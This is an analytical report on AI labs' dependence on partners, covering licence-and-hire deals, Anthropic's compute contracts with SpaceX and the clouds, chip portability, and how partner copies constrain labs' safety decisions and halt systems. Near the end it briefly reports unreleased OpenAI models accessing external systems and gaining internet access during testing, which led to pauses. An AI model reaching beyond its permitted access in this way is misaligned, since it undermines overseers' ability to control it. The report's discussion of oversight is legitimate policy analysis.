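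Nvidia used the same licence-and-hire method to get the technology of Groq, a competitor, and the engineers who understood it. Groq designs chips, so the deal did not centre on weights.

Judging by the prices, the buyers seem to have cared more about the people than the models. Character.AI's models were not better than Google's own in 2024, and Google's licence to them was not exclusive. Google was paying largely for Shazeer, who in an earlier stint at the company had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Microsoft is not known to have built a major product on Inflection's models, but Suleyman went on to run its consumer AI business and then its effort to develop its own models.

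Character.AI's users could still talk to its chatbots after the Google deal, and the service stayed popular. The company's main problems concerned child safety. Families sued it over the deaths of underage users, and it later barred under-18s from open-ended chats. State attorneys general also wrote to Character.AI and other chatbot companies about the issue.

The licence soon mattered much less to Google than the researchers it hired. Character.AI's models dated from 2024, and Google has long since built better ones with those researchers' help.

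### What researchers add to a copy of the weights

After their deals, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI still owned their weights and could keep using them, because the licences were non-exclusive, but many of the people who had made them had left for the hiring companies. None of the three start-ups went on to build a leading general-purpose model.

Character.AI's engineers could keep millions of conversations running, add features and adapt models that other companies had published, but they no longer trained large models from scratch. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, likewise said in late 2024 that the company was no longer trying to build the next generation of models.

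However, a shortage of money was also a cause. All three companies had been struggling to pay for larger training runs, which was one reason they accepted these deals. When Adept announced its deal, it said that continuing with its original plan would have diverted too much attention from the product to raising money. A start-up that had kept its whole team but found no more money might also have stopped training large models.

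Even so, there are practical reasons why weights go out of date without researchers. A competent engineering team can still keep a finished model in service, which mostly means running known software on known machines. The team can restart servers, fix bugs and reduce costs without knowing why the model's developers chose its design.

Training a model's successor involves many decisions that the model's weights do not record. The weights result from the choices that worked and contain almost no information about those that failed. Suppose a partner has a lab's latest model and its full code, and starts training a version ten times larger. Three weeks in, the model stops improving. The cause might be faulty data, a setting that works only at smaller sizes or a defect in the chips. Researchers who saw the same pattern in an earlier run may recognise it within a day. Engineers who have only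 the finished model and its code have to find the cause by experiment, and each experiment uses expensive computing power.

A contract can require a lab to share its methods, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft does, but written methods are a poor substitute for the people who developed them. If the researchers behind OpenAI's chain-of-thought techniques had worked for Suleyman at Microsoft, he could have asked them directly instead of depending on what OpenAI chose to share.

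Researchers without a licence remember what worked, but they have to write new code, collect new data and train a new model before they have anything to sell, and their old employer may sue if the result too closely resembles its own work. Rebuilding takes time even for an experienced team with a rich employer. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff in March 2024 and did not release MAI-1-preview, its first large general-purpose model trained entirely in-house, until August 2025.

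Google's deal with Windsurf shows how much faster a team can move when it brings a licence with it. Four months after Mohan and his colleagues arrived, Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, similar to Windsurf's. A code editor is far quicker to build than a frontier model, so the licence explains only part of the gap between four months and seventeen.

A repeat of November 2023 would now cost Microsoft far more. The $25 billion estimate was about 29 percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation at the time. The same share of the $852 billion valuation reported in May 2026 would be almost $250 billion. This is only a rough guide because employees' holdings have changed and Microsoft could try to hire a few dozen key researchers instead of everyone. Microsoft still has its licence to OpenAI's models, so any researchers it hired could probably keep working with those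 models.

Anthropic's partners are not publicly known to have a licence like the one Microsoft has to OpenAI's technology. If a group of Anthropic researchers left for Amazon or Google, they would probably have to leave Claude's weights and code behind, even if a copy of the model was running in their new employer's data centre.

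## Withdrawing computing power: notice periods, commitments and the cost of moving

A lab that owns its weights outright and keeps all its researchers can still be unable to train its next model or serve its customers if the companies that rent it chips withdraw them. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is the clearest case. SpaceX has no published right to copy, run or sell Claude, but it owns the data centres, and from early 2027 it can take them back on 90 days' notice.

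### The agreement of May 2026

SpaceX entered the AI business in February 2026 by buying xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which develops the Grok models. xAI had built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1 to train Grok, then moved its training to the larger Colossus 2. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Grok's users did not use all of the older site's capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg article, reports that SpaceX had also struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of signal delays and mismatched chips.

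Anthropic had been rationing access to Claude, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. On 6 May it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers and stopped lowering the limits for Pro and Max subscribers at busy times. Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, wrote that the capacity was for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

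The deal soon grew. SpaceX's June prospectus, the document it gave investors before its stock-market listing, put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 chips across both sites. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out both versions from the two companies' filings.

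Anthropic and SpaceX have not published their agreements, including any clauses on Anthropic's models and data. Customers of a computing service normally keep their own software and data, and no known term gives SpaceX a licence to Claude. If the deal ended, Anthropic would presumably remove its weights from SpaceX's machines and keep running the same models elsewhere, to the extent that it had other chips available.

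### What the companies filed and what Musk posted

Musk has posted about the deal several times on X in terms that do not match the filings. Soon after the announcement, he wrote that SpaceX could take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes the post in full and presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention the condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

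Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its registration statement that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, in a passage that Willison reproduced. News reports, including Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), then described a three-year deal worth almost $45 billion. On 28 May Musk objected that it was only a 180-day lease, which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice "thereafter". According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term and would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce.

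SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June helps to reconcile the two accounts. It described an initial three-month period, after which either party could give 90 days' notice. The deal would therefore have lasted at least about 180 days, which matches Musk's figure. But he described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after it, which would have lasted at least nine months.

The October terms have replaced both versions. The two agreements now have fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. Neither company can cancel until then, and the notice period is still 90 days.

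| Statement | Who made it, and where | Is it a contract term? |
|---|---|---|
| Either side may cancel on 90 days' notice | SpaceX and Anthropic, in their filings | Yes, and still in force |
| No cancellation before January and March 2027 | Anthropic, in its October filing | Yes, the current term |
| $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | SpaceX, in its filings | Yes, but the companies have since enlarged the deal |
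| A 180-day lease | Musk, on X | Not in those words; it fits the minimum length under the June terms |
| A "reasonable off-ramp" | Musk, on X | No published term requires one |
| SpaceX may reclaim the capacity if Claude harms humanity | Musk, on X | Unknown; neither company has disclosed such a clause |

The harm clause has had the most attention, but it may add little to SpaceX's power. SpaceX told the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that either side could use the 90-day exit "without adverse contractual consequences". Once the fixed periods are over, SpaceX can end the deal for any reason, without having to show that Claude has harmed anyone. A harm clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act during the fixed periods or switch off the machines with less than 90 days' warning.

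Musk's opinion of Anthropic therefore matters more than the wording. He had called the company "evil" three months before the deal, but changed his mind after spending time with its senior staff. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance of surviving two years and attributed the remaining 20 percent to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

### The payments Anthropic cannot escape

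Anthropic's contracts with its three large cloud partners work differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in an amended filing of 10 November. Anthropic expected $70.7 billion of that to fall due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

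The best public breakdown comes from the amendment of 2 November, when the total was $895.4 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum for each cloud company, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the exit terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
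| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After an uncorrected breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the fixed periods |

Anthropic owes the first three sums, $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic would pay only part of it if either side ended the agreement early.

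About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, is conditional or terminable. Some of these deals depend on whether the supplier can find financing, a building or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its site. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional money by the end of September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It is unclear how much of the SpaceX deal this category includes, but at least part of the deal must be counted elsewhere, because SpaceX's bills for July to September alone, at $3.1 billion a month, would be more than twice the $4.3 billion.

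Anthropic plans to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but leaves that estimate out of the table of commitments in its filing.

These contracts protect Anthropic from a supplier's sudden exit much better than the SpaceX deal does, but they limit its board in another way. If the board held back a new model for six months over a safety concern, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers roughly $35 billion over that time, while many of its customers could leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes this mismatch and reports that, as of June, customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8 billion of future business.

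Anthropic could afford such a delay for now. By Sean's count, it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit before it raised any money from its listing, about twice what it owed for the year. A stop of several years would be harder to afford. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

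### If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027

Suppose the fixed period of the first agreement ends on 15 January 2027, and SpaceX gives notice on that agreement the same day and on the second on 15 March. The exact days are assumptions because Anthropic's filing gives only the months. Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest possible exits at early April and the end of May.

| Date in 2027 | What happens at SpaceX | Other capacity Anthropic expects |
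|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Notice on the first agreement; the machines keep running | Nearly a gigawatt from Amazon, due by the end of 2026, and the first of its Azure capacity |
| 15 March | Notice on the second agreement | The first gigawatt of chips from AMD, due at some point before July |
| 15 April | The first agreement ends | As above |
| 13 June | The second agreement ends | The first part of 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, due to start during 2027 |
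| Late 2027 | Nothing left to withdraw | The first of 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Kentucky |

Anthropic would lose a great deal if SpaceX withdrew its computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, an unnamed "Customer B" paid SpaceX $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic. Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure that quarter was $9.86 billion, so about half of it seems to have gone to SpaceX. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing capacity was smaller than its share of the bill, because Anthropic says short-term computing "costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the company's loss that quarter to its spending on short-term computing.

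The number of chips that the $3.1 billion a month pays for is not public. At June's price per chip, that sum would pay for about 800,000, which would draw around 1.1 gigawatts if they used as much power as those in Colossus 1. Newer chips cost more and use more power, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the computing power Anthropic would have to replace.

#### What would go first

All the machines would stay on in January, and Anthropic would have three months to look for other short-term capacity, negotiate with SpaceX and postpone any work that needed the machines after April.

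Anthropic would probably cut free use first, because it brings in no revenue. Subscribers on flat monthly plans would come next. Extra capacity from SpaceX let Anthropic raise their limits in May, and the company could lower them again within a day. Companies that pay per request would be the last to notice. They provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and could move to a competitor quickly if the service became unreliable. Customers who use Claude through the services that Amazon and Google run themselves might see no change.

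If Anthropic lost a large supplier, it could also keep its paid service going for months by training less and using those chips to serve customers. Kahn reports that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while research and development of future models cost $9.7 billion. He describes the larger sum as computing and infrastructure, but it probably includes other expenses, since Zinner's figures imply a total computing bill of only about $9 billion. Serving customers still took little more than a quarter of that bill.

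The main damage would therefore be to the next model. If Anthropic moved research chips to customer service in April and did not get equivalent capacity until autumn, a training run planned for the spring might start half a year late, and competitors would use that time to improve their own models. SpaceX would have forced Anthropic's leaders to divide fewer chips between customers and research, though they would still decide how to divide them.

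#### How well the replacements would fit

The capacity scheduled for 2027 is larger than what SpaceX could withdraw, but Anthropic ordered these chips to grow, and using them as replacements would mean giving up that growth. AMD's first gigawatt might arrive almost exactly when a replacement is needed. However, most of the large deliveries are due after June, and AMD's depends on agreement about pricing and financing.

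The replacement would cost less per unit than SpaceX's capacity, so it is quite possible that Anthropic, not SpaceX, will give notice. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX deal first. In November the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered a report that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027 (*马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that he thought the opposite was more likely.

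SpaceX's power to hurt Anthropic is greatest in the first half of 2027, when it can already give notice but most of the replacement computing power has not arrived. If that arrives on time, notice given a year later would be a much smaller problem.

### Moving a model to other chips

Even with enough chips, a lab cannot run code written for Nvidia's CUDA unchanged on another manufacturer's chips. Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA, and Amazon's Trainium chips use a set of tools called Neuron. The weights and the arithmetic stay the same, and the arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers.

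To move a model from Nvidia's chips to Trainium, engineers first rewrite the kernels, the small, heavily used programs they had tuned for Nvidia's chips. They then divide the model among the new chips, which differ from Nvidia's in how much memory they have and how they are connected. The new chips may round numbers slightly differently, so the engineers test whether the model's answers are still as good. Finally, they tune the whole system until it is fast enough to be worth running.

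Inference is easier to move than training. A company serving a model can add new machines one group at a time and send them more requests as they prove reliable. A training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months. The lab can save its progress and resume elsewhere, but the model has to be divided differently across the new machines, and they have to exchange data fast enough. A small software fault may only show up weeks later, as a worse model.

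OpenAI took 17 months to move to Azure after its first deal with Microsoft, even though Microsoft wanted the move as much as OpenAI did. That is only a loose guide to how long a move would take today. OpenAI's systems are far larger now, but cloud companies and labs have better tools and much more practice.

FTC staff concluded in a 2025 study that cloud partnerships could make it harder for labs to switch providers, both technically and contractually. Labs adapt their software to a partner's chips, and that work loses much of its value if they leave. They also had to spend a large share of the partner's investment on that partner's cloud. The contractual barrier has probably grown since then. Anthropic could quickly move a job from Amazon's chips to Google's, but it would still owe Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036.

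Anthropic has already done much of the technical work needed to move between suppliers. It trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and has built software that assigns each job to a suitable kind of chip, including AMD's, across its suppliers. That software took "years of significant investment", according to the passages of its prospectus that Forlini quotes. Leaving SpaceX would be easiest if Anthropic could find other Nvidia machines, possibly from Azure, because the same kernels would mostly work on them.

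### Pressure that stops short of termination

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that its computing power could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers. Termination is the most drastic of these and the easiest to see coming. A supplier that wanted something from a lab could more easily deliver late, ask for more money or decline to sign the next contract.

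Deliberately slow delivery is hard to prove, because data centres run late for many innocent reasons. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving behind schedule, Sean reports. If Microsoft delivered late to Anthropic, Anthropic could cancel the late block of capacity and stop owing money for it, but it would still lack the chips. Up to $15 billion of Amazon's promised financing becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so a late Amazon data centre could perhaps delay the money as well.

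Google got a stronger remedy when it rented chips from SpaceX. Under their June 2026 agreement, SpaceX had to deliver about 110,000 chips by 30 September. If SpaceX missed that date by more than a month, Google could leave or take fewer chips for a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. A firm date with a penalty makes deliberate delay much less attractive. The public summaries of Anthropic's agreements do not show whether they include similar terms.

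SpaceX would most plausibly use its exit clause to raise the price. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, argued on a podcast in November that SpaceX could cancel and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price, and that Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected newly elected state governors to slow the building of data centres, which would make existing ones more valuable. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Musk replied that this "works both ways", since SpaceX would earn less if computing became plentiful and cheap.

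Google's deal with SpaceX gives Palihapitiya's numbers some support. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per chip, while Anthropic's June price works out at about $3,800. The comparison may well overstate the difference, because Google could be getting newer chips, but it suggests that SpaceX could ask for considerably more.

There is a limit to what Anthropic could afford, though. Double the current rate would be $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged about $5.7 billion a month. It would probably keep the computing power it needed most and give up the rest. Anthropic has more protection with its large cloud partners because, as far as the public terms show, they cannot simply cancel their contracts to reopen the price. Anthropic has blacked out the chip prices in those contracts, so outsiders cannot tell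 whether the contracts allow increases.

**Refusing to renew** a contract gives a lab years of notice, because it knows in advance when the contract ends. Amazon's contract runs until 2036. But a growing lab needs new capacity long before its old contracts expire, and a cloud company can decline to sell it more at any time. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors its cloud partners could "prioritize their own compute needs". A partner that did so would break no promise, so no court could order it to sell the additional chips, and the lab might have no evidence that the refusal was meant as pressure.

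### What the suppliers would lose

Cloud companies also depend on labs, and could lose a lot of money by cutting one off. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI accounts for roughly 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. In October 2025, OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Ending the relationship would put that future revenue at risk and damage a company of which Microsoft owns about 27 percent.

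SpaceX is even more exposed. Customer B provided 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, and *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than half of SpaceX's income now comes from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, twice what SpaceX earned from all its businesses in 2025.

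Whether this protects a lab depends on how quickly the supplier could find another customer. In May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on them, partly because it could "easily" redeploy the capacity while frontier computing was so scarce. SpaceX had a reason to say this, since admitting dependence might have obliged it to publish the contracts. But the answer was believable, at least for the newer site. SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok, so it would probably have to rent that site to another customer.

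When chips are scarce, the supplier loses less by withdrawing computing power and the lab loses more. If SpaceX took six weeks to find a new tenant for all the capacity, it would lose about $4.3 billion in rent, while Anthropic might lose half a year on its next model. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could rent elsewhere for less and SpaceX could face months of empty data centres, so SpaceX would have to worry about Anthropic giving notice.

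The large clouds also have proportionally less to lose. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19 percent of the work AWS had under contract at the end of September. That is enough to make Amazon careful, but Amazon would survive the loss without much trouble. Because all of these suppliers develop AI models themselves, each could use some of the freed chips to compete with the lab it had stopped serving.

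### Several clouds, leased chips and the lab's own data centres

Anthropic's main defence is to buy from many suppliers, which works well if only one of them withdraws. If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic, the company would still have Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its software already runs on all their machines. But they could replace the lost capacity only if at least one of them had unused chips. Anthropic keeps few chips in reserve itself, judging by the $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity it bought in a single quarter. The defence is also weaker against problems that affect every supplier at once, such as a chip shortage or a halt to new data centres.

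Leasing chips directly protects a lab better if a supplier changes its mind. According to the Reuters story, neither party can cancel Anthropic's leases through Broadcom except after a default. A cloud company might want its machines back for its own models, but Broadcom cannot take the chips back while Anthropic pays the rent. The risk for Anthropic is instead that it will be unable to pay the lease obligations, which the September draft put at about $161.2 billion.

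Anthropic calls its plan for dedicated data centres Anthropic Direct. Other companies secure the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases what is inside. In Kentucky, TeraWulf has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts for 20 years. A landlord with a 20-year lease has much less power over its tenant than a cloud company that can end its contract on 90 days' notice, but Anthropic still relies on the landlord to keep the electricity and cooling running.

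Many of these projects depend on borrowed money. A separate financing company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, capefearadvisors found. Anthropic warned investors that if its partners could not get financing, its capacity could arrive late, cost more or never come. Musk claimed in October that lenders had "almost entirely" stopped funding companies that earn money only from AI data centres. He competes with those companies to sell computing power, so he has an interest in saying this, but if he is right, Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer than it planned.

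Anthropic still depends on Google at dedicated sites, because Google designs the TPU chips that Anthropic leases and much of the software they need. Google could not easily take back chips already running in someone else's building, but it could put its own orders for the next generation ahead of Anthropic's. A lab with leased chips and a long lease can keep running its existing models through almost any dispute with a supplier, but it still needs a supplier willing to sell it the chips for a larger model.

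## What a partner's copy does to the lab's safety decisions

Suppose a lab releases a model and learns a month later that people can easily trick the model into helping them break into hospital networks. A cloud partner that runs its own copy may not think the problem is serious enough to cut off its customers.

The companies also have different duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Amazon's and Google's charters contain no such commitment.

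| Decision | If a partner hosts the model for customers | If a partner holds a licensed copy for its own products |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | The lab can hold back the weights, unless a contract promises them by a certain date | The partner may be able to release first, if it already has the weights |
| Add safeguards | The partner has to install the new version or filter | The partner can ignore the update unless the licence requires it |
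| Withdraw a model | The partner has to take it off its service | The partner can keep using it until the licence ends, unless the contract provides for recall |
| Limit its uses | The partner has to pass the lab's rules on to customers and enforce them | The licence sets the limits, and the lab cannot add to them alone |

**Delaying a release** is the easiest of these decisions for a lab to make alone, because a partner cannot run weights it has not received. A parity clause may set when the partner gets a model that the lab is releasing elsewhere, but it does not normally require the lab to release anything.

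OpenAI wanted Microsoft to slow down its integration of GPT-4 into the Bing search engine, warning that it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft already had the model and went ahead anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The public began using GPT-4 through Bing's chatbot in February 2023, about five weeks before the date OpenAI chose for its own release. The chatbot soon became known for its disturbing conversations with a New York Times journalist.

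A lab can add safeguards by training a model to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights, or by using separate programs called classifiers to screen requests and answers. On its own service, Anthropic can update either for all its customers at once. On Bedrock, Amazon would have to install the update. Amazon also does not share Bedrock customers' prompts with Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot search them for a new kind of attack and has to rely on Amazon to notice it.

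A licensed copy gives the partner even more freedom. Microsoft's rights include OpenAI's fine-tuning code, which Microsoft could use to make a model refuse dangerous requests more or less often.

**Withdrawing a model** from a partner's service takes the partner's cooperation, and Google already sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it hosts. A contract could require the partner to remove a model within hours of a safety notice and prove that it had deleted the weights. Alternatively, the lab could encrypt the weights and give the partner keys that expire every few days, so the model stops working unless the lab renews them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have such an arrangement with a partner.

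**Limits on use** are mostly contract terms backed by monitoring. When a partner runs the service, the partner sees the requests and can close accounts, while the lab may not know who the customers are. To ban a use it now allows, the lab would need the partner to change its terms for customers. A partner with a licensed copy could object that its licence contains no such ban.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

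Microsoft and OpenAI tried to solve this problem with a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a response to that year's UK AI Safety Summit. The companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any law required them, and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The board would then examine a model before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes its use in a partner's products. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

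Formally, then, the board covered Microsoft's copies as well as OpenAI's. But Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

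Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a fuller account that The New Yorker published in April 2026. According to that account, the test took place in 2022, against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

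Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the company had not used GPT-4 in India, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had. Its earlier chatbot tests in India may have added to the confusion. In 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That statement is compatible with a later test of GPT-4 but gives no indication of one.

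The India test was among the concerns that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, TechCrunch reports. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in her deposition that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto. If the early reviews were that informal, Microsoft would have found it easier to skip one.

Nobody has reported that the test hurt anyone. The accounts of it come from critics of how OpenAI handled safety, but Microsoft eventually confirmed the main fact. Microsoft had the model, the search engine and the machines, so it could start the test without the board's approval. The board could have stopped it only if Microsoft's staff had treated the board's approval as a requirement.

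### When a second review makes a release safer

A partner's review can still catch things a lab misses. Microsoft's engineers know how people use a search engine or an office program, and may test for problems OpenAI's researchers would not think of. A partner can also slow down a lab that is in a hurry. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If a lab's own leaders try to avoid a review, it helps if someone outside the lab expects to see the result.

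A second safety review can make releases safer or riskier, depending on whether the lab or its partner can release a model alone. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a release, the dangerous model gets out 1% of the time. If either can release it alone, it gets out 19% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one reviewer.

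The two companies' real mistakes are correlated because both see many of the same test results and both earn money from an early release, so the true figures would be closer together. The India test fits the second case, because OpenAI advised against the release and Microsoft's approval was enough.

In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published its own safety rules, a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its model development from 2027, with an emphasis on keeping humans in control of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Such rules could also make Microsoft a more demanding reviewer of other companies' models. They would protect the public most if Microsoft applied them in addition to the lab's restrictions rather than in place of them.

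### What "appropriate safety guardrails" could require

In October 2025 Microsoft gained rights to models OpenAI builds after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI used that phrase only about post-AGI models, so it does not clearly add any duty for the models Microsoft runs today.

The term "guardrails" could mean several things. Suppose that in 2029 OpenAI has a post-AGI model that could help someone design a biological weapon. The guardrails might be safeguards that Microsoft has to run around its copy, such as classifiers and monitoring. They might let OpenAI deliver a weaker version with the dangerous knowledge removed. Or they might be a condition of delivery, so that Microsoft would receive nothing until its security met an agreed standard. The last would give OpenAI's board by far the most control, because the board could refuse before a copy left the company.

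The companies did not name anyone to enforce the guardrails. The only job they announced for the expert panel was to verify a declaration of AGI, and the October announcement does not mention the Deployment Safety Board. Unless the full contract provides something else, OpenAI would have to enforce the guardrails itself by refusing delivery or suing for breach.

A judge would then have to decide what "appropriate" means for a kind of system that did not exist when the companies signed, probably by looking at the rest of the contract and at what other AI companies do. That could take months, and the vague wording would help whichever company preferred to leave things as they were. OpenAI can hold on to the weights during the dispute if it has not yet delivered them, but once it has, Microsoft can keep running its copy.

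### How far the pauses and halt systems of 2026 reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since set out its controls for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

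OpenAI has also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that tracks every research workload in which a model is producing output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. If the system itself fails, the models also stop. OpenAI rents most of its machines, so a system like this can work in someone else's data centre, provided OpenAI's software runs the model there.

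OpenAI describes Control Room as covering its own "research infrastructure". Microsoft's use of its licensed copy to answer Copilot users is part of Microsoft's product, not OpenAI's research. OpenAI is not known to have published anything suggesting that a halt order would stop Microsoft's copy.

OpenAI's written policies have a similar limit. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary, although EU law requires frontier labs to have such a policy. Halting development would not stop anyone from running an existing model. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed another rule about training, that labs should need structured safety documentation before they continue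 any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Microsoft could also receive an unreleased model that OpenAI's risk assessments don't cover. The assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models that OpenAI has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally". Microsoft appears to have rights to some models that OpenAI never releases. It is unclear whether Microsoft's use of such a model would count as a deployment by OpenAI if OpenAI handed it over before deploying it.

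Anthropic's measures also cover its own work. In November it postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from that month to January at the earliest. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

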